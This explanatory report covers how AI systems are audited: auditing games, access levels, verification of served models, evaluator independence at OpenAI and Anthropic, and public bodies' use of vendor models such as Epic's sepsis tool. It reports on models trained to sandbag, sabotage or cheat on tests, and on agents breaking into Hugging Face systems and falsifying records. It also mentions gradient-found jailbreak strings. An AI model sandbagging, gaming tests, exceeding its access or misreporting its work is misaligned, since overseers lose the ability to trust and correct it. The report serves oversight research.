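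The agents often failed to use evidence that their tools had found. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the tests. An interpretability tool found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents improve. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, so a stronger one might gain more from white-box tools. The best black-box tools also need controls that many commercial services do not offer, such as the option to have a model continue raw text.

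A model that hides an ability is harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. With 160 hours of working time and access to the internal activity of five models, the auditors classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still fewer than they would get on average by tossing a coin.

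Permission to train the models was more useful than that score suggests. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test, it recovered its full ability. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not reveal which models had been sandbagging. But to judge how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator needs to know what it can do more than whether it was hiding that ability.

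Open sabotage is easier to detect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

In all of these games, researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the model, so they knew the right answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to behaviour that arises by itself. The success rates are therefore a better guide to which tools help than to how often an audit would catch a fault in practice.

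### Where black-box access falls short

Casper and colleagues claim that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their strongest argument is that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Three thousand tests without a failure can show that a model seldom fails on ordinary cases, but someone trying to make it fail will look for unusual ones. White-box access makes those much easier to find. A training algorithm uses slopes to work out how to change the weights, and an attacker can use them to work out how to change the input. Researchers have used this method to find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that nobody would have thought to try.

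An outsider who can see only a system's outputs can't study its parts separately. For instance, they can't tell whether GPT-4.1 is refusing to give an answer or its weights don't contain one. A developer that knows the questions in a black-box test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

The experiments since 2024 support the claim for some purposes. Auditors with only black-box access could not spot falsified answers when they had nothing else to compare them with. Only further training brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Tracing a fault to its cause usually takes the weights, the data or both. But outputs alone were enough to measure a gap between groups and to find nearly all the planted flaws in the stroke models.

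The best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box ones. This does not refute Casper and colleagues, because a careful auditor with white-box access can use those tools too and loses nothing by having more access. But the benchmark does show that current white-box tools often add little and can waste an investigator's time. Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer more queries, or a look at the training data, to a full set of weights.

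Access to data has also helped auditors. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Access to the developer's documents helps too, because auditors who know what the developer has already tested can concentrate on the rest.

They also ask auditors to state what access they had. This would be worth doing even if their main claim were wrong, because a report of no hidden objective is much weaker evidence from a team that could only chat with the model than from one that also searched its training data.

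### What open weights add and leave out

Publishing a model's weights gives white-box access to anyone with suitable computers. Researchers need no permission, and the developer does not see their questions. They can study the model without a commercial service's filters, and others can repeat their work years later on the same file. Open weights also made much of the research in this field possible. Both *AuditBench* and the British sandbagging game used versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and all four models in the lie detection experiment were open-weight.

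What people learn from an open model sometimes applies to closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't prevent all white-box research on its weaknesses.

The memory needed to run a large model is a practical obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes just to hold them, far more than an ordinary computer has. The largest open-weight models are many times that size.

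Weights also leave out most of the model's history. To explain why Llama 3.1 memorised *Harry Potter* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, researchers would probably need the complete training data, including how often each passage appeared. The weights don't include a deployed system's prompt, filters or records of use either.

There is also a limit in principle to what outsiders can learn from a model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model a trainer can know something about the model that nobody holding the weights could feasibly find.

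### Whether the model inspected is the model in use

An inspection helps the public only if the outsider examines the same model that people use. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, mention that case as a warning about pre-release AI tests. They add that even an honest developer's system may behave differently after release, because its users and the data it receives change.

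The company that runs a model also has a financial reason to change it. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. A provider could also make smaller changes. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model can't check its hidden prompt, how much reasoning it does before it answers, or its precision (how finely the provider rounds the weights).

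To detect a substitution, a tester can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. If the tester compared only how often each answered "yes" to a single question, and the rate was near 50 per cent, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points would take about 770 answers from each. Testers therefore combine many prompts and compare whole texts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models gave outputs measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published.

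A difference does not prove fraud, since the provider may have rounded the weights to save money or changed a setting. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders rarely have if the model is closed. A provider that recognises the test could use the real model to answer it and a cheaper one for everyone else, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the machine's own operator can't look into or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if a single weight changed, and signs a statement containing the fingerprint. A user can check whether this matches the fingerprint of the model an evaluator inspected. Enclaves slow a model down relatively little, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its signing keys. Researchers with physical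 access to some machines have extracted such keys.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then supply each answer with a proof that the committed model produced that answer. Checking the proof takes much less work than running the model.

A simpler check from the 1970s shows how that is possible. Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. A customer can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

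A × (B × r) = C × r

Suppose table A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider reports 51 instead of 50. If the customer picks r = (1, 2), multiplying B by r and then A by the result gives (63, 143), while multiplying the reported product by r gives (63, 145). The mismatch shows that the reported product is wrong. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. Modern proofs apply random checks to an entire calculation, and the best of them also work when the customer can't see the weights.

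In February 2026 Pal and colleagues still described proofs that hide the weights as infeasible for large models. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a working prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs would let users detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who alters answers before they reach the user. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper about a rival system, a FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes per request. A computer has checked the protocol's mathematics, while the programs that implement it have had ordinary testing.

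Cost is the main obstacle. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally, so few providers would prove every answer. Random checks could be enough. Suppose a provider had to record its answers first and then prove 50 that an evaluator picked at random. If it had substituted a cheaper model for one answer in ten, the chance of being caught would be

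1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent

FlashProve also proves the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services use rounded decimals, so their answers can differ slightly from that version's. Song has designed a system that proves the rounded-decimal calculation instead. *Sable* doesn't keep the weights secret, and about 20,000 of its proofs could leak all the weights of a closed model, so it suits evaluators of open-weight models.

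If an evaluator has examined a set of weights and confirmed their fingerprint, a user can use these proofs to check that an answer came from those weights. The proofs do not show that the evaluator found every fault, and they cover only the calculation the provider committed to. The lender that rejects anyone who has recently moved house could supply a valid proof for every score its model produced, and applicants would still not know about the filter.

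## Relying on evaluators who see what the public cannot

A person can use cryptography to confirm that an evaluator inspected the right model, but still has to take the evaluator's word for what the inspection found. Philosophers call it testimony when someone learns that something is true from another person's statement, without examining the evidence themselves. Patients rely on testimony when a laboratory reports a blood test, and most people know their own date of birth only through testimony.

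In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even scientists must rely on testimony. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Other physicists can at least repeat such an experiment, but when a developer opens its records to only one team, nobody else can repeat that team's work.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how laypeople can judge an expert whose evidence they can't assess. He suggested looking at how well the expert argues, whether other experts agree, and the expert's credentials, interests and track record. Agreement helps only if the other experts reached their views independently, which they can't do without seeing the evidence.

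### When an evaluator's word is worth taking

An evaluator of AI models needs enough access to find evidence, the competence to interpret it, independence from the developer, and freedom to publish unwelcome results. A simple calculation shows how a weakness in one can undo the others.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault. A competent evaluator with good access finds 16 of the 20 and never reports a fault that isn't there. The other 4 faulty models get a clean report, as do the 80 sound ones, so a model with a clean report has a fault with probability

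4 / 84 ≈ 5 per cent

Suppose the developer can get half of the 16 critical reports softened until they read as clean. There are then 92 clean reports, 12 of them about faulty models, and the probability rises to 13 per cent. The result would be the same if the evaluator could publish everything but had such poor access that it found only 8 of the 20 faults.

If the developer could instead only veto critical reports, a clean report would be as reliable as before. But the public would hear about fewer faults, and could not tell a vetoed report from an evaluation that never took place.

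### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. The third, from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

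OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second they pointed out gaps in it. OpenAI invited them back after each report, for a total of six days, and supplied a fuller set of data. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The extra visits are to OpenAI's credit, but they also show that the investigators' first view of the incident depended on what the company had chosen to extract.

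The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including the order of events, how they cooperated and why they joined the attack. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix, and they did not check its published report on the incident. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

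The investigators' competence and access were both limited. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. To protect its intellectual property, it removed some figures and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can see which words are the agents' own. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

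METR took no payment for the analysis, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues disclose a more serious pressure in a footnote, which is that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

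Few evaluators would admit that their wording was softened, and the admission is a reason to trust them. But readers can't tell which sentences were softened. The softening can't have gone very far, since the published report says that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that some had falsified parts of their records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its second large investigation of the year, METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors could advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on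 test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic provided free use of its models but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

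METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in reaching them. The company said it aimed to take out confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Readers could still check part of the case, because METR published its analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9,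 and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

On the public evidence alone, Anthropic might have sped up hardly at all or almost tripled its pace. METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. One missing part, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

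The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR's own team was not unanimous. Another expert might read the same material differently, but nobody outside can examine it. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The public still learned something it could not have learned otherwise, because METR had read both the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as speeding up research considerably, but not doubling its pace. The confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed in its *Review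 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even an evaluator with full access can't tell the public what nobody knows. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Even then, neither Anthropic nor the evaluators could fully explain the models.

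Testimony also loses detail when others report it. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that it continues to assess. It also said that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement is weak corroboration because fast progress may appeal to investors.

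Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic said it had redacted the document because publication would help its competitors, but a confidential copy would not be published. The remaining danger is a leak, as it is with the training data that courts have protected by order. Anthropic could fairly argue that every extra reader adds to that danger, but it didn't explain in its letter why a parliamentary committee couldn't keep the document safe.

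### Who controls publication

METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to the practice in September 2026 and compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

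*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have such access and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. They have company equipment, desks and internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

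Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

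The fear of leaks is reasonable. According to a list of METR's publications, METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Anthropic adds that some details could help malicious users and that others, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive.

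Both proposed measures would have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly about their company's safety practices if a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two companies at once would make it difficult to compare companies, as METR did in its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to each company's most capable internal models.

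Even when an evaluator has the editorial independence it was promised, readers may see little of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence to release. The terms have varied between evaluations, as the table shows.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators saw | What the developer could remove | What it removed |
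|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts and messages, with six days on site | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Some figures, and all but 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

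The terms in the middle row come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had agreed to write before Anthropic announced the newer arrangements. Anthropic had the most power over that review but removed nothing, probably because the reviewers worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. The eleven weeks of deep access gave METR much better evidence, but most of the best evidence was too sensitive for Anthropic to release. More generally, according to a Reuters source, the information that developers most want to protect is often the information that shows how risky a model is.

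METR's main safeguard is that it may always disclose that a developer redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This makes it harder to pass off a softened report as a clean one. But the developer still decides what counts as a secret. A neutral third party with access to the full text could settle disputes over particular passages, much as a judge does when companies in a lawsuit claim that documents are confidential.

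### Funding, friendships and access that can end

The blogger SE Gyges rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

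METR's record counts against the suspicion that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, though the objection about independence fairly describes METR's position. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic for drawing on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk. In November, it suggested that the figure Anthropic published was less informative than it could have been. Goldman would count the May and November criticisms as evidence of a useful but short track record.

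Gyges's points about staffing and authority are stronger. Two and a half people can't examine everything that a company of Anthropic's size does. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the company could turn down individual requests for data. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September.

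Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. METR takes no fees from developers for its assessments and raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose a developer's goodwill without running short of money, although it would also lose its access. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and pays it for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

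Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. It concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because it also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

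Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could answer that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even a billion dollars from Anthropic over five years would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue for that period.

The history of financial auditing suggests that an evaluator's independence is not well protected just because a client provides little of its income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about 52 million dollars from the energy company Enron, well under 1 per cent of its revenue, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading, and Enron collapsed the next year. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Congress responded in 2002 by barring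 auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. No comparable rule stops an AI evaluator from also selling its client's products.

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can refuse bad terms more easily when it can point to conditions that its peers also expect. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them. Critics can also object that the evaluators set the standard for their own independence.

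A stricter standard that excluded everyone with a former colleague at the company would make evaluators more independent but less competent, because most people who understand the newest models have worked at a developer or alongside people who do. Financial auditing largely avoids this problem because thousands of accountants can audit a company they have no connection with. Until AI evaluation has a similar supply of people, disclosing ties and assigning staff with fewer of them may be the best that evaluators can do.

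### Levels of assurance and state laws

Readers of an evaluation also need a way to tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they see more non-public information and check more of the company's statements. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

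The six days at OpenAI would probably fall at the lowest level. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave it the kind of access that belongs at a higher level, but it still could not have been sure of detecting deception. METR acknowledged a similar weakness in October 2025, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It also had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, so the public, in relying on METR's word, was also relying partly on Anthropic's.

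Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, raises a more basic objection in her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that everyone can read, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, a high assurance level would show how hard the auditors had looked, but would not guarantee that their question had a reliable answer. This is a strong argument for publishing evidence wherever possible, but confidential inspections can still settle simpler questions, such as whether a company ran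 the tests it says it ran.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply even if it reports that evaluators had little involvement. Compulsory audits would address Gyges's objection that a company can end evaluators' access whenever it likes, but the conflict of interest would remain if the company still chose and paid the auditor.

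### What employees know

Employees can also tell the public what happens inside a developer, and evaluators depend on them too. Some of what employees know isn't in any dataset. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. Someone reading the company's records wouldn't see the experiments that people had skipped.

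Employees can also be wrong about matters beyond their own work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence of how much faster the company was progressing, since a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. It estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster.

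Frank conversation between staff and evaluators came into dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

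The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because they don't know what information was involved or how OpenAI treats similar cases. OpenAI did not stop working with METR altogether. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks spent testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, which had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. But even if OpenAI's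 account is entirely correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, since few people will risk their job when they aren't sure what the rules allow.

The law gives employees limited protection. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. A developer that wants evaluators to learn what its staff know could state in writing what employees may tell a named evaluator, and let them speak without a manager in the room. Employees would then know beforehand whether they could lose their jobs over what they say.

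## Public bodies that use a model they did not build

METR's evaluators could interview Anthropic's staff and study the company's internal data. A city or public hospital that buys a model rarely gets similar access, although it has to answer for the decisions it makes with the model. How much it can learn depends on vendor control, meaning the vendor's power to decide what the buyer may inspect, test, log and disclose, and when the model changes. Vendors have this power partly because they often run the model on their own computers, and partly because they usually write the contract.

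When a vendor controls the model, knowledge about it is split between the vendor and the public body, as it was for the lender that rented its scoring model. The vendor knows how it built and tested the model, while the public body knows how its staff used the outputs and learns, sometimes months later, which were right.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without.

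Andrew Wong and colleagues checked that figure against the records of the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They studied 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient had sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 843. The share of alerts that were right was therefore

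843 / 6,971 ≈ 12 per cent

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, while picking the same number of patients at random would have caught 18 per cent. The model's practical benefit was smaller still, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and treated late.

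Epic and the University of Michigan researchers reached different results because they defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, so its model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotic orders were among the inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan researchers discounted alerts that came after a clinician had acted. They could do this without the model's weights because the hospital recorded when its doctors acted.

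The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Texas, where it caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it further on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The table shows the new version's performance with the alert threshold set in each system to catch 60 per cent of cases.

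| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, and the results broadly agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. But no single threshold would have suited all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

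The last column concerns a weakness that Epic itself had found. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring those early scores. Epic could warn its customers, but counting the patients it affected required a hospital's own records. At Michigan, nearly a third of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that first hour and had no blood count.

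A hospital can also test a model before anyone relies on it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version for almost six months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), Epic fixed the design, the inputs and the training settings, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own data and trained the model on about 250,000 visits.

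The researchers then compared three standard definitions of sepsis, using the same scores and patients. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. When they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the model's own definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cut-off did not cause a similar drop. A buyer who sees one AUROC figure in a sales document can't tell which definition and cut-off produced it.

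The model's measured performance also depends on how its scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version of the sepsis model with one result per patient, and 0.62 with every 15-minute score counted separately.

Some hospitals kept using the first version despite its bad results. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. Vendor control can't explain this, since a better version was available. Hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, and a hospital that has never measured its model's performance has little reason to replace it.

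### Two Dutch cities

Rotterdam had possession of its welfare fraud model but did not know how it treated different groups. From 2017 the city used the model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, the model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Rotterdam built it with help from Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic now pays as an evaluator. The city paused the model in 2021. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biased results.

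Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for material on systems of this kind. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model file. The journalists also obtained the training data and the code, so they could run the model and see how each input changed a person's score. They found evidence that the model discriminated against vulnerable groups. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code designed to check for this, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

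Rotterdam had the model file, the data and the results of past investigations, which were all that outsiders needed to test the model. No vendor prevented the city from doing the same, and a better contract would not have helped, because nobody at the city was responsible for testing it. Rotterdam still deserves credit for its openness, which exposed it to criticism that less open cities avoided.

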